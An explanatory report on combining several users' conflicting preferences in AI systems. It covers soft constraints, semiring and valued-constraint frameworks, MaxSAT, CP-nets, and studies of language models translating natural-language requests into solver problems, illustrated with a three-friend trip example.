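# Combining the conflicting preferences of several users in AI systems: soft constraints and voting

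## The problem of one decision for several users

Preference aggregation means turning what several people want into one decision for all of them. Friends do it when they agree on a restaurant, and a scheduling program does it when it finds one meeting time for six calendars. People can usually improvise a procedure from experience or common sense and, as Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computational Social Choice*, may not realise that researchers study the problem. Improvised procedures can be poor ones. In participatory budgeting, for instance, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget, and cities generally fund the projects with the most votes, a method that is provably suboptimal in both fairness and efficiency.

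Several kinds of AI systems must combine different parties' preferences into one decision. In *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018) mention recommender systems, group product configuration, and a team of robots exploring a distant planet, where each robot has its own job and preferences but the team needs a single plan. Training language models on human ratings is a less obvious case. According to Baumeister and colleagues, the standard training method is equivalent to the Borda count, an 18th-century voting method, with the raters as voters.

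The users of a decision are the parties whose preferences count in it. Writers on voting call them voters, and writers on constraints often call them agents. An AI agent, by contrast, is an AI system that itself acts or votes.

### A trip for three

Ana, Ben and Cai want to travel together. They have two things to settle, the place (coast or town) and the month (May or June). Each of these is a variable, meaning one feature of the decision with a finite list of possible values. The list is the variable's domain. An outcome is one complete decision, with a value for every variable, so "coast in June" is an outcome and "coast" on its own is not. In symbols, if the variables have domains D₁, D₂, …, Dₚ, the set of outcomes is the product D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₚ, which contains every way of taking one value from each domain. For the trip that makes 2 × 2 = 4 outcomes. Each traveller gives each of them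 a score from 0 to 10:

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast in May | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Coast in June | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Town in May | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Town in June | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All four outcomes are possible here. A hard constraint is a requirement that every acceptable outcome must meet. If the town's only hotel closed in May, the group would have a hard constraint that ruled out town in May, whatever Cai thought of it. A soft constraint is a function that gives each combination of values of some variables a degree of preference or a penalty. Ana's column in the table is a soft constraint on both variables, while a flat bonus of three points for the coast would be a soft constraint on the place alone.

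Confusing hard constraints with preferences causes trouble in practice. Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2008), in *Preferences in constraint satisfaction and optimization*, give the example of a university timetable. The rule that no teacher can take two classes at once is a hard constraint, while a teacher's wish not to work on Fridays is a preference. If the timetabler enters every such wish as a hard constraint, soon no timetable can satisfy them all. Even if one does exist, hard constraints cannot distinguish a timetable that everyone likes from one that merely breaks no rules.

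The three columns of the table together form a profile, the preferences of all users. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a profile into one outcome or one collective ranking of the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines such a rule as a function on a whole set of admissible profiles. A compromise that suits these three friends is therefore not yet a rule, because a rule must also produce a result for the next group, with different scores.

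One thing nearly everybody asks of a rule is that it should not waste an easy improvement. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no available change would help one user without hurting another. Suppose the friends could also visit the town in July, with scores of 5, 6 and 6. That outcome would not be efficient, since town in June is better for Ana and just as good for the other two. (A weaker version of the test rejects an outcome only when all users strictly prefer some other one. Town in July would pass it, because Ben and Cai are indifferent.)

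In the actual table, however, all four outcomes are efficient, so efficiency cannot decide between them. Any move away from coast in May makes Ana and Ben worse off, any move away from town in May makes Cai worse off, and neither June outcome can be improved for one user without making another worse off.

So the group needs some further principle, but three reasonable procedures give three different outcomes. Majority voting picks coast in May, adding up the scores picks coast in June, and making the least happy traveller as happy as possible picks town in June. The procedures differ in how much weight they give Cai's strong dislike of the coast in May against the two people who love it.

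### Rankings and scores

The disagreement arises partly because the procedures take different inputs. Rossi and colleagues distinguish preferences of the form "I like this at level 10" from those of the form "I like this more than that". The first kind is numerical, or cardinal, while the second is ordinal and yields only a ranking. A voting rule, in the strict sense, aggregates rankings or approvals (a yes or no to each outcome) and ignores numerical scores.

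Ana and Ben both rank the outcomes in the order coast in May, coast in June, town in June, town in May. Cai's ranking is the reverse. The rankings show only that two people disagree with one, while the scores also show how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another. If the group goes to the coast, moving the trip from May to June lowers Ana's and Ben's scores by one point each and raises Cai's by four.

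But people's scores can be used together only if they are comparable, and the kind of comparison depends on the method. Finding the least happy traveller requires comparing levels, such as whether Ana's 6 is really higher than Cai's 4. Adding up scores requires comparing differences, so a point lost by Ana must be as large as a point gained by Cai. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 work founded the modern theory of collective choice, held that such comparisons have no meaning. Amartya Sen, another economist, answered that a planner who has to judge people's welfare may be justified in using them, and may even be unable to do without them. In an election, the argument for rankings is more practical, since voters often cannot provide more than a ranking.

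Stretching each user's scale so that the favourite outcome scores 10 and the worst scores 0 makes the scores look comparable, but it builds in a judgement about how to compare users. Cai already uses the full range, while Ana's lowest score is 2 and Ben's is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a modest eater who is content with cheap food and another who finds only caviar satisfactory. Stretching the scales counts the two as equally well off once each has the preferred meal, which is not obviously fair. The example of Ana, Ben and Cai therefore uses their original scores and assumes that a 6 from one of them means the same as a 6 from another.

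### Too many outcomes to list

Three people can score four outcomes in a minute, but the number of outcomes is the product of the domain sizes, so every new variable multiplies it. If the friends choose a destination, a week, a means of transport, a type of lodging and a main activity, with six options for each, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 outcomes. At five seconds per score, each traveller would need almost eleven hours. Ranking all the outcomes would take even longer, because it can require close to 90,000 pairwise comparisons. A sixth variable with six options would raise the number of outcomes to 46,656.

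Even ten yes-or-no questions produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2008), in *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains*, regard as more than any voter would care to write out.

The shortcut of asking each user only for a favourite loses all the information about acceptable second choices, which is where a compromise would come from. With three users and 7,776 outcomes, the users will probably name three different favourites, each with one vote. Chevaleyre and colleagues note that the winner in such a case is in effect random.

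Another shortcut is to ask about each variable separately, which takes only 5 × 6 = 30 judgements per person instead of 7,776. This works if preferences are separable, meaning that what a user wants for one variable never depends on the values of the others. Preferences are not separable even in the small trip example. Ana and Ben prefer May at the coast but June in town, while Cai prefers June at the coast and May in town. None of them can choose between May and June without knowing where they are going. Lang and Xia (2016), in the handbook chapter *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, call separability a patently unrealistic assumption in many contexts. Their examples include a dinner menu, where the main course affects the choice of wine, and referendums on several taxes at once, where a voter may have a limit on the total.

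The remaining option is to describe preferences in pieces that are larger than one variable but much smaller than a whole outcome. Suppose a traveller's preferences about the five-variable trip can be described by four links between pairs of variables, with destination linked to week, week to transport, and so on along a chain. Each link needs a table of 6 × 6 = 36 numbers, so the traveller needs 144 numbers instead of the 7,776 required to score every possible trip separately. The saving depends on the preferences breaking up in this way, so there is none for a person who cares about all five variables in combination.

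Even with a compact description, the system still has to search for a good outcome. A computer can check 7,776 outcomes almost instantly, but twenty variables with six values each give about 3.7 quadrillion. Finding the best outcome under soft constraints is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large case. Some structures, including chains of links like the one above, are much easier to solve.

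### Where the methods come from

Two lines of research meet in this problem. One began in constraint programming, a branch of AI in which a person states the constraints and a general-purpose program searches for values that satisfy them. Real problems often had too many constraints for any solution to exist, so in the early 1990s researchers started to replace yes-or-no constraints with ones that could be satisfied to a degree. Rossi and colleagues date the first general framework to 1992, fuzzy constraints (with satisfaction levels between 0 and 1) to 1993, and two further general frameworks to 1995. The other line began in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, which goes back to 18th-century France. Social choice theorists mostly asked whether a procedure with certain properties could exist. Lang, in the 2008 talk *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, observed that how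 to compute the result, and how hard that is, had received much less attention. A few computer scientists took up those questions in the late 1980s, and many more did in the early 2000s. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, in *Introduction to Computational Social Choice* (2016), trace the field's name to the announcement of a workshop in Amsterdam in 2006. The two lines were complementary, since voting theory had many rules but usually assumed a short list of candidates, while AI researchers had compact ways of describing preferences over enormous lists. Those descriptions suited a single person better than a group. Dalla Pozza, Pini and colleagues explain in *Multi-Agent Soft Constraint Aggregation via Sequential Voting* (2011) that if several users' soft constraints go into one problem, one user's low opinion of a single value can lower the rating of every outcome that contains it, even if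 everyone else likes it. They proposed that users state their preferences as soft constraints and then vote.

The combined field is still mostly theoretical. Baumeister and colleagues, who work in it, write that after 25 years of progress, studies that build and test a system for a real group are the exception. Much of what researchers know about these methods therefore comes from proofs and simulations, and less from observing how the results affect people.

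### The steps of the task

The designer of a system that makes such decisions has to work in a certain order. The designer first writes each user's preferences as constraints, separating the hard ones from the soft ones, and then collects the preferences by asking people questions they can answer and translating the replies into a form that a solver can use. The next step is to choose an aggregation rule, which is where the three answers for the trip diverge. The system then computes the outcome, either over all variables together or one variable at a time. The designer must also guard against a majority outvoting someone like Cai on every question, and against a user getting a better outcome by reporting false preferences.

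## Writing each user's preferences as constraints

A program that searches for a good outcome under soft constraints needs one operation to compare two levels of preference and another to compute an outcome's overall level when one constraint rates it highly and another rates it poorly. Bistarelli, Montanari and Rossi (1997), in *Semiring-based constraint satisfaction and optimization*, built a general framework on these two operations. Once a designer has chosen them, the same definitions and many of the same algorithms apply whether the levels are costs, probabilities or degrees of liking.

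### One framework for several kinds of constraint

The framework's central structure is a c-semiring, written ⟨A, +, ×, 0, 1⟩. A is the set of levels, + compares two levels, × combines them, and 0 and 1 are the worst and best levels. The symbols do not have their ordinary arithmetic meanings. For example, if the levels are penalties, × is addition, + returns the smaller number, "0" is an infinite penalty, and "1" is no penalty. Level b is at least as good as level a exactly when a + b = b. If + returns the larger number, then 0.4 + 0.7 = 0.7, so 0.7 is the better level.

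The operations must also obey some rules, which *Semiring-Based CSPs and Valued CSPs* (Bistarelli, Montanari and colleagues, 1999) justifies one by one (a CSP is a constraint satisfaction problem). The order in which constraints are combined must not matter, or the result would depend on how a user happened to list them. Combining any level with the best level leaves it unchanged, and combining it with the worst level gives the worst level. A combination is never better than any of its parts, so adding a constraint cannot raise an outcome's level. A designer therefore has to write a three-point bonus for the coast as a three-point penalty for the town, which puts the outcomes in the same order.

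To find the level of a complete outcome, the program looks up the level that each constraint gives to the values it covers, and combines them all with ×. Four choices of semiring cover most uses:

| Constraints | Levels | How levels combine | Better level | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | false, true | logical "and" | true | false | true |
| Fuzzy | 0 to 1 | minimum | higher | 0 | 1 |
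| Weighted | costs from 0 to ∞ | sum | lower | ∞ | 0 |
| Probabilistic | 0 to 1 | product | higher | 0 | 1 |

Classical constraints only allow or forbid outcomes. With fuzzy constraints, each outcome is scored by its weakest point, and the solver looks for the outcome with the highest score. With weighted constraints, it minimises the total penalty. Bistarelli and colleagues compare these two aims to egalitarianism and utilitarianism in social welfare theory. The friends' disagreement about whether to protect the least happy traveller or add up the scores can therefore also arise within one person's preferences. If Ana likes everything about a trip except the price, a fuzzy solver rates the whole trip by its price, while a weighted solver lets the other features make up for it.

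Probabilistic constraints represent uncertainty about whether a constraint applies. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the town's hotel closes in May and, independently, a 0.2 chance that a rail strike rules out all travel in May. Town in May then has a 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 chance of being possible, coast in May has 0.8, and the June trips have 1. These probabilities don't depend on the travellers' preferences. The framework also has uses outside decision-making. *ConArg* (2012) lists the same four semirings in describing a program that analyses which arguments in a dispute hold up against the others.

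### Valued constraints and MaxSAT

Thomas Schiex, Hélène Fargier and Gérard Verfaillie developed the other general framework of 1995, valued constraints. In its basic form, it gives each ordinary yes-or-no constraint a value for the damage done by breaking it. A solver combines the values of all the broken constraints and looks for the outcome with the least damage. Hard constraints get a special top value, which marks breaking them as unacceptable.

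In their joint 1999 comparison, the two teams showed that a designer can translate between the frameworks whenever the levels form a single scale from worst to best. Semirings also allow levels that do not form such a scale. The teams give the example of a computer network whose operator wants to minimise total computing time and give the least-used machine as much work as possible. Each level is then a pair of numbers, and if one plan is better on time and another on workload, neither is better overall.

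Translations are useful because a solver for one kind of constraint can then handle another. Logarithms turn products into sums, so a probability p that an outcome is possible becomes a penalty of −ln p. The 0.7 and 0.8 above become penalties of 0.36 and 0.22, which add up to 0.58, or −ln of their product, 0.56. Bistarelli and colleagues conclude that probabilistic constraints need no special algorithms, since those for weighted constraints will do.

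A related format is weighted partial MaxSAT. Its variables are all true or false, and its constraints are clauses, meaning statements joined by "or". Hard clauses must hold, each soft clause has a weight, and the solver minimises the total weight of the soft clauses that fail. Ana's preferences fit into three soft clauses if her penalty for an outcome is the number of points by which it falls short of 10:

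- "coast or June", with weight 8
- "coast or May", with weight 4
- "town or May", with weight 1

Town in May breaks only the clause with weight 8, town in June only the clause with weight 4, and coast in June only the clause with weight 1. Coast in May breaks none. The resulting penalties of 8, 4, 1 and 0 are exactly Ana's. If the hotel closes in May, "coast or June" becomes a hard clause. A variable with more than two values needs one true-or-false variable per value, plus hard clauses that make exactly one of them true.

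*Semiring-Based and Valued CSPs Revisited*, a retrospective on the two frameworks by Bistarelli, Fargier and colleagues, lists weighted partial MaxSAT among the special cases that toulbar2 can handle. Toulbar2 is an open-source solver for weighted constraints that grew out of the work on valued constraints. Researchers have used such methods to design proteins, so the methods are not limited to toy problems like the trip.

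### A fuzzy problem worked through

Dalla Pozza and colleagues illustrate fuzzy constraints with three variables, x, y and z, each of which can take the value a or b. One constraint links x with y, another links y with z, and a third applies to y alone, with ratings of 0.4 for a and 0.7 for b. With so few variables, all eight combinations of values can be listed. The product column, which is not part of their example, shows what a solver would get by multiplying the same numbers.

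| x, y, z | Link x–y | y alone | Link y–z | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, a | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.324 |
| a, a, b | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.072 |
| a, b, a | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.112 |
| a, b, b | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.280 |
| b, a, a | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.252 |
| b, a, b | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.056 |
| b, b, a | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.084 |
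| b, b, b | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.210 |

The best level is 0.5, and two outcomes reach it. A solver can find this without the table, by a method called directional arc consistency. The method passes preference levels along the links, starting from the far end, so that each value of a variable ends up with the best level still achievable further along. For a value v of x, the new level is

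f_x(v) = max over w of min( f_x(v), f_xy(v, w), f_y(w) ),

where w runs through the values of y, f_x and f_y are the levels of the single variables, and f_xy is the level of the pair.

With the order x, y, z, the solver begins with the link between y and z. The value y = a has level 0.4. Its best match is z = a, which gives min(0.4, 0.9) = 0.4, so its level stays the same. The value y = b starts at 0.7. It gets 0.2 with z = a and 0.5 with z = b, so the solver lowers it to 0.5. The solver then moves to the link between x and y. For x = a, choosing y = a gives min(0.9, 0.4) = 0.4 and choosing y = b gives min(0.8, 0.5) = 0.5, so x = a drops from 1 to 0.5. For x = b, the two results are min(0.7, 0.4) = 0.4 and min(0.6, 0.5) = 0.5, so x = b also drops to 0.5.

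The solver has now established that no outcome can do better than 0.5. To find an outcome, it goes through the variables in the other direction, without ever having to undo a choice. It picks x = a, then y = b, then z = b, because these values of y and z keep the result at 0.5.

The method is hardly worth the effort for eight outcomes, but it helps with larger problems because the work grows with the number of links rather than the number of outcomes. In a chain of twenty variables with six values each, the solver checks 19 × 36 = 684 pairs of values instead of 3.7 quadrillion outcomes. The method works on any tree, which is a network of links with no loops. Pini, Rossi and Venable add in *Bribery in Voting With Soft Constraints* that networks with loops are also manageable if they have bounded treewidth, which roughly means that they are close to being trees.

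The table also shows a weakness of the fuzzy approach. The two winners tie at 0.5, although the one with x = a is better on the first link (0.8 against 0.6) and equal on everything else. Because the fuzzy approach ranks outcomes by their minimum level, it ignores all differences above 0.5 once that level is unavoidable. Researchers call this the drowning effect. A lexicographic version avoids it by comparing the weakest points first and, if they tie, the next weakest. Multiplying the levels also breaks the tie between those two outcomes, but then the winner is a different outcome, the one with a for all three variables. The preference that the numbers express therefore depends on how the solver combines them.

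No rule for combining levels keeps the advantages of the minimum and also accounts for every additional violation. Under the minimum, combining a level between the best and the worst with itself leaves it unchanged, but a rule that accounts for every additional violation must make the result worse. Bistarelli and colleagues prove that no rule can do both when there are more than two levels.

The minimum is easy to compute with because repeating a value doesn't change the result, so a fuzzy solver can safely pass the same level along a link twice. Suppose instead that the levels are costs to be added, and that going in May adds at least €50 for transport. A solver that passes this cost to May twice adds €100. A single pass along a tree avoids this double counting, but in networks with loops the solver has to make repeated passes, and early attempts to extend the method to sums could run forever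 or change the problem. In the solution Schiex found in 2000, the solver subtracts €50 from the transport constraint whenever it adds €50 to May, so every outcome keeps the same total. The solver can collect the costs that no outcome avoids into a lower bound and use it to discard branches of the search that can't improve on the best outcome found so far.

### Conditional rankings

Ana may not know whether coast in June deserves a 9 or an 8, but still be certain that May is the better month at the coast. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, records statements of that form without any numbers. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, define it as a diagram with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the value of one can affect what the user wants for the other. The variables at the tails of the arrows are the parents. Each variable has a table that ranks its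 values for every combination of its parents' values. Ana's CP-net has an arrow from place to month and these tables:

| Variable | Condition | Ana prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Place | none | coast to town |
| Month | coast | May to June |
| Month | town | June to May |

Every preference statement applies only when other things are equal. Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife while they were shopping that a round table was better than a square one. He meant that a round table was better than an otherwise similar square one, not that any round table was better than any square one.

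A CP-net compares outcomes through improving flips, which Apt, Rossi and Venable describe in *CP-nets and Nash equilibria* as changes to one variable that are improvements according to that variable's table. One outcome is better than another if a chain of improving flips leads from the second to the first. In Ana's CP-net, such a chain runs from town in May to town in June, then to coast in June, and then to coast in May. The chain includes all four outcomes, so three short statements reproduce Ana's entire ranking. Ben's CP-net is the same as Ana's, and Cai's has every preference reversed.

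The ranking is usually incomplete. Suppose a fourth traveller, Dina, prefers the coast whatever the month and May whatever the place. Coast in May is then the best outcome and town in June the worst, but no chain connects coast in June with town in May, because the only improving flip from either one leads to coast in May. The two outcomes are incomparable rather than equally good, since Dina has never said whether the place matters more than the month. This matters only if coast in May sells out, when the friends cannot tell from the CP-net what Dina would like instead.

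Ana's CP-net ranks coast in June, which has the wrong month, above town in June, which has the wrong place. Boutilier and colleagues show that this follows from the "other things equal" reading, which gives the preference on a parent priority over the preference on its child. An arrow therefore indicates importance as well as dependence, which may surprise a person filling in the tables. Another user might not care about the place and only want the month to suit it, May for the coast and June for the town. If the designer draws an arrow from place to month and enters "indifferent" for the place, the tables contradict each other. Coast in May is better than coast in June, which is as good as town in June. Town in June is better than town in May, which is as good as coast in May, so coast in May would have to be better than itself. Merging place and month into one variable with four values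 solves the problem.

Arrows that form a loop can also leave no best outcome. Apt and colleagues give an example that, in terms of the trip, describes someone who prefers May if the trip is to the coast and June if it is to town, but also prefers town in May and the coast in June. Each outcome then has an improving flip to another, so none is best. Without loops, there is always exactly one best outcome (if the tables contain no ties), and the program can find it easily by giving each variable its most preferred value, parents before children.

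Comparing two given outcomes is harder. A chain of improving flips may have to change the same variable many times, so the program cannot just check the variables in which the outcomes differ. The comparison is NP-hard even for CP-nets without loops. In general it is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is harder still. For CP-nets in which no variable has more than one parent, Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks*, found a method with a running time proportional to the number of variables. For loop-free CP-nets in general, it is often enough to ask whether the program may place outcome A above outcome B without contradicting the user's preferences, rather than whether A is better than B. According to *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021), the program can answer this easier question for at least one of the two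 possible orders in time proportional to the number of variables.

Bigot and colleagues also attach probabilities to the rows of the tables, for cases where a system does not know the user well. If 70 of 100 earlier customers preferred May at the coast, the row "at the coast, May over June" gets a probability of 0.7. This treats the rows as independent, though real people's preferences often are not. The results are still exact for any two outcomes that differ in a single variable. Lukasiewicz and Malizia study CP-nets for several users. These raise questions about voting, which this report discusses later, along with voting on one feature at a time.

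### Choosing between the languages

The choice of representation depends first on what users can tell the system. Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues (2009), in *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences*, point out that it is easier to say that one prefers red wine to white than to give red 0.7 and white 0.4. Numbers make sense if they already exist, as prices and travel times do, or if the aggregation rule uses the strength of preferences. A CP-net, like any ranking, does not record that strength.

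Constraints suit strict requirements better than CP-nets do, because a CP-net ranks outcomes but cannot exclude any. Domshlak and colleagues had in mind companies that sell configurable products, where the maker knows which components fit together and the customer has conditional preferences. If the maker's rules exclude the customer's ideal product, the program must look for the best remaining one, which may require the difficult comparisons between outcomes.

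The arrows of a CP-net put one variable before another, but users may disagree about the order. For example, one user may choose the month to suit the place, while another does the reverse. Dalla Pozza and colleagues prefer soft constraints partly because a soft constraint on place and month has no direction, so users don't need to agree on one.

With soft constraints, comparing two outcomes is easy because the program only has to compute the level of each, but finding the best outcome is NP-hard unless the links form a tree or something close to one. A loop-free CP-net makes it easy to find the best outcome but hard to compare two. CP-nets can therefore work well for a system that only needs each user's favourite, while soft constraints are better for one that must repeatedly check whether a user would accept one proposal over another.

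A system can also collect a CP-net and translate it into weighted constraints. Domshlak and colleagues give each variable a weight large enough to outweigh everything that depends on it. A variable without children gets weight 1. For any other variable, they multiply each child's weight by that child's number of values and add the results. For Ana, month gets weight 1 and place gets 1 × 2 = 2. The penalties are then 0 for coast in May, 1 for coast in June, 2 for town in June and 3 for town in May, which is the correct order. For Dina, both weights are 1, so the two incomparable outcomes tie with a penalty of 1. In larger networks, the translation may also rank one incomparable outcome above another, which adds a preference that the user never stated.

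These costs can be used to compare outcomes for one user, but they do not measure how much anybody cares. Adding them up for Ana, Ben and Cai gives coast in May the lowest total, 3, against 4 for coast in June, but the friends' real scores favour coast in June. The translation makes all the steps in each ranking the same size, so the costs do not show how strongly Cai objects.

### Dislikes, impossibilities and other modelling errors

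A programmer might turn the friends' scores out of 10 into fuzzy constraints by dividing them by 10, but this turns a score of 0 into a prohibition. Ana's 9 becomes 0.9, while Cai's 0 for coast in May stays 0, which means "not allowed" in a fuzzy problem. The program would therefore rule out the trip, although Cai said only that it was the least attractive of the four.

The same mistake in a weighted problem is to enter an infinite penalty for Cai for the coast in May, where the correct penalty is 10. With the correct penalties, the group's totals are 8 for the coast in June, 10 for the coast in May, 12 for the town in June and 17 for the town in May. The infinite penalty leaves the coast in June in first place, so nobody would notice the error in testing. If the coast then sells out for June, the friends should go to the coast in May, but the program picks the town in June because the infinite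 penalty gives Cai a veto that Cai never asked for.

The opposite error is to write an impossibility as a dislike. Suppose Cai travels alone and the town's hotel is closed in May. If the designer enters the closure as a penalty of 3, town in May has a total penalty of 3 and town in June has a total of 4, so the program books the closed hotel. To rule out an option reliably, a penalty must be infinite or larger than anything the other penalties could add up to.

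Such mistakes are easy to make because 0 is the worst level in a fuzzy problem but the best in a weighted problem. Domshlak and colleagues order the worst and best weighted levels correctly in one section but reverse them in another.

Repeating a preference can also distort the result. If Ana's dislike of the town appears in both a constraint about places and one about beaches, a weighted solver counts it twice, while a fuzzy solver is unaffected. A user may also say "at the coast I prefer May" and later "at the coast in a tent I prefer June", meaning the later statement to override the earlier one for tents. Read literally, the two statements contradict each other for every camping trip to the coast, so the designer has to restrict the earlier one to trips without a tent.

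Asking users which outcomes they could not accept at all, separately from their 0 to 10 ratings, avoids the problem with Cai's 0. The program rules out the unacceptable outcomes with hard constraints and moves the ratings away from the bottom of the fuzzy scale, for instance by using (score + 1) / 11, which turns a 0 into 0.09. A fuzzy solver uses only the order of the levels, so this change does not affect its choice among the permitted outcomes. But somebody has to ask Cai whether the 0 meant "I would enjoy this least" or "I have an exam that month", because no formula, programmer or language model that turns Cai's messages into constraints can determine this otherwise.

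## Collecting preferences and translating them for a solver

Most people would describe the holiday they want in everyday language rather than as a set of weighted clauses. Cai would probably write "please not the coast in May, though I could live with June", and somebody then has to turn that into constraints. This used to require an expert or a user willing to learn a specialised planning language. A newer approach uses a language model to translate the request into a formal problem. An exact solver, a program guaranteed to find the best outcome of the problem it receives, then solves it.

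### From a message to a solution

Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, tested this division of labour. The language model first drafts a plan that lists the variables, hard constraints and preferences. It then writes Python code that encodes the problem in MaxSAT format and calls the solver. If the code crashes or prints its result in the wrong form, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. It gets no feedback on whether its answer was right, which the researchers check separately against their own encoding.

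One of their examples has six jobs for a single machine, with rules about which job comes before which and a preferred deadline for each. When GPT-5.5 answered directly, it started job 1 at time 2 and job 2 at time 5, although job 2 had to come first. When it wrote an encoding for the solver instead, the resulting schedule obeyed every rule and missed one deadline, which no schedule could have met. (Job 1 was due to start at time 0, but two other jobs had to precede it.)

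The full test has 75 problems, 25 in each of three families: scheduling, choosing the largest group of points in a network with no two of them linked, and choosing a collection of sets that covers everything on a list. Each problem comes in four versions, one without added preferences and three with different preferences added, for 300 cases in total. An answer is accepted only if it breaks no hard constraint and reaches the best possible total. For comparison, the models also tried answering directly, reasoning step by step before answering, and writing ordinary code without a solver. The table gives the percentage of accepted answers for one of the two stronger models and one of the two weaker ones.

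| Problems | Model | Direct answer | Ordinary code | Solver, no plan | Solver, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 32 | 51 |
| Network | Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| Scheduling | GPT-5.5 | 0 | 9 | 41 | 56 |
| Scheduling | Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| Covering | GPT-5.5 | 29 | 45 | 76 | 82 |
| Covering | Qwen3-Coder | 17 | 25 | 49 | 29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5.5, with 56%, 59% and 87% in the last column. Step-by-step reasoning hardly helped on the first two families, where no model got above 4%. Drafting a plan first helped the stronger models but often hurt the weaker ones, probably because they carried mistakes from the plan into the code.

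The solver clearly helps, but success rates still fall when preferences are added. On the network problems, GPT-5.5 with a plan succeeded in 96% of the cases without added preferences, and in 72%, 28% and 8% of the cases in the three versions with them. Each case has only one set of preferences, as if from a single user, so the study does not test whether a model can keep several people's wishes apart or combine them. Orvalho and colleagues also expect real requests to be more ambiguous than the descriptions in the study, and sometimes inconsistent.

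### Requirements, preferences and their order

The model has to identify the requirements in a message and then rank the preferences. The SoftOR benchmark, introduced in *ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026), tests this with 355 problems about travel, staff rosters and other planning tasks. In the travel problems, only the wording shows the priority. Words of obligation such as "must" mark requirements, words of intention mark strong preferences, and words of desire mark weak ones.

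ASTOR translates a problem in two steps. The language model writes it in a restricted formal language with separate places for hard constraints, soft constraints and priorities, and an ordinary program converts the result into solver code. ASTOR solved 88.5% of 355 problems, compared with 84.8% for the best alternative, which combines several model calls, and 83.7% for a single request for solver code. Its lead over the best alternative is about 13 problems and depends on the model. With the weakest model, on a sample of 45 problems, ASTOR solved 27% and plain solver code solved 44%.

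Ranking preferences is difficult because it can be done by weight or in order of priority, and the two methods can give different schedules. Goel and colleagues illustrate them with a nurse called Alice, who works eight-hour shifts and needs at least 16 hours this week. She strongly prefers to work on Monday and Tuesday and slightly prefers to work on Thursday, while her manager wants to keep her hours low. A weighted formulation might give a penalty of 3 points for missing a strong preference, 1 point for missing a slight one, and 1 point for every hour worked. Alice then works on Monday and Tuesday only, since a Thursday shift would add 8 penalty points and remove 1. A lexicographic formulation satisfies the preferences in order of priority and uses the hours only to break ties, so Alice works on Thursday as well.

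ASTOR made six errors on the 75 problems that the researchers wrote themselves. In five of them, the model had added cost and preferences together, so the solver gave up preferences to save money. In the sixth, the model gave top priority to the preferences that, according to the request, should be dropped first.

The benchmark also includes 15 hospital rosters, which come closest to the case of several users because they combine the requests of many nurses. The original data gave the requests weights of 1, 2 and 3, which the researchers replaced with "slightly prefers", "prefers" and "strongly prefers". ASTOR found the best roster in eight cases, and plain solver code did so in nine. Most of the misses were small, but they point to a difficulty with using words instead of weights. The words rank the preferences but don't give the ratios between them, which are needed to calculate a weighted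 total. The total also assumes that all the nurses mean the same thing by "strongly".

Users can also label their own constraints. In the planning system described in *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they write rules in plain language and mark each one as hard or soft. An earlier version had a slider for how strictly to enforce a rule, but users could not tell what the numbers meant. U-Define has a language model write three plans rather than searching for the best one. A formal checker then tests the plans against the hard rules, and another language model rates how well they meet the soft ones.

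Twelve people used the system to plan a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party, each with both hard and soft rules, with only hard rules, with only soft rules, and with neither. They rated the version with both as more useful and more satisfying than the versions with only hard rules or none. Its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the version with only soft rules, but participants needed to make fewer corrections with it. They easily forgave a missed soft rule, but a single missed hard rule was a "deal breaker" for one of them. Six professionals who tried the system on their own work relied mostly on hard rules for things like budgets and deadlines and often left the soft rules blank. Both groups were small, and each participant worked alone, including in the holiday task, where one parent entered the whole family's wishes.

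### Requests that nothing can satisfy

Some requests are impossible whatever the other users want. *Ontology-Mediated Neurosymbolic Constraint Acquisition from Multiple Stakeholders* (Bischof, Kainz and Valerio, Siemens, 2026) proposes catching these before any optimisation begins. Its example is a business park with solar panels, batteries and chargers for electric cars. Car owners tell one AI assistant when they will leave and how much charge they want. The charger operator tells another about power limits and reserves, and hardware specifications supply the physical limits. The system translates all of this into a shared formal vocabulary, marking the limits as hard constraints and the owners' wishes as soft ones with numerical priorities.

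When a user submits a wish, the system temporarily treats it as a hard constraint and checks it against only the existing hard constraints. A request to put 90 kWh into a battery that holds 60 kWh fails this test. The system then returns a minimal set of hard constraints that conflict with the request, which the assistant uses to explain the problem to the owner and ask for a different request.

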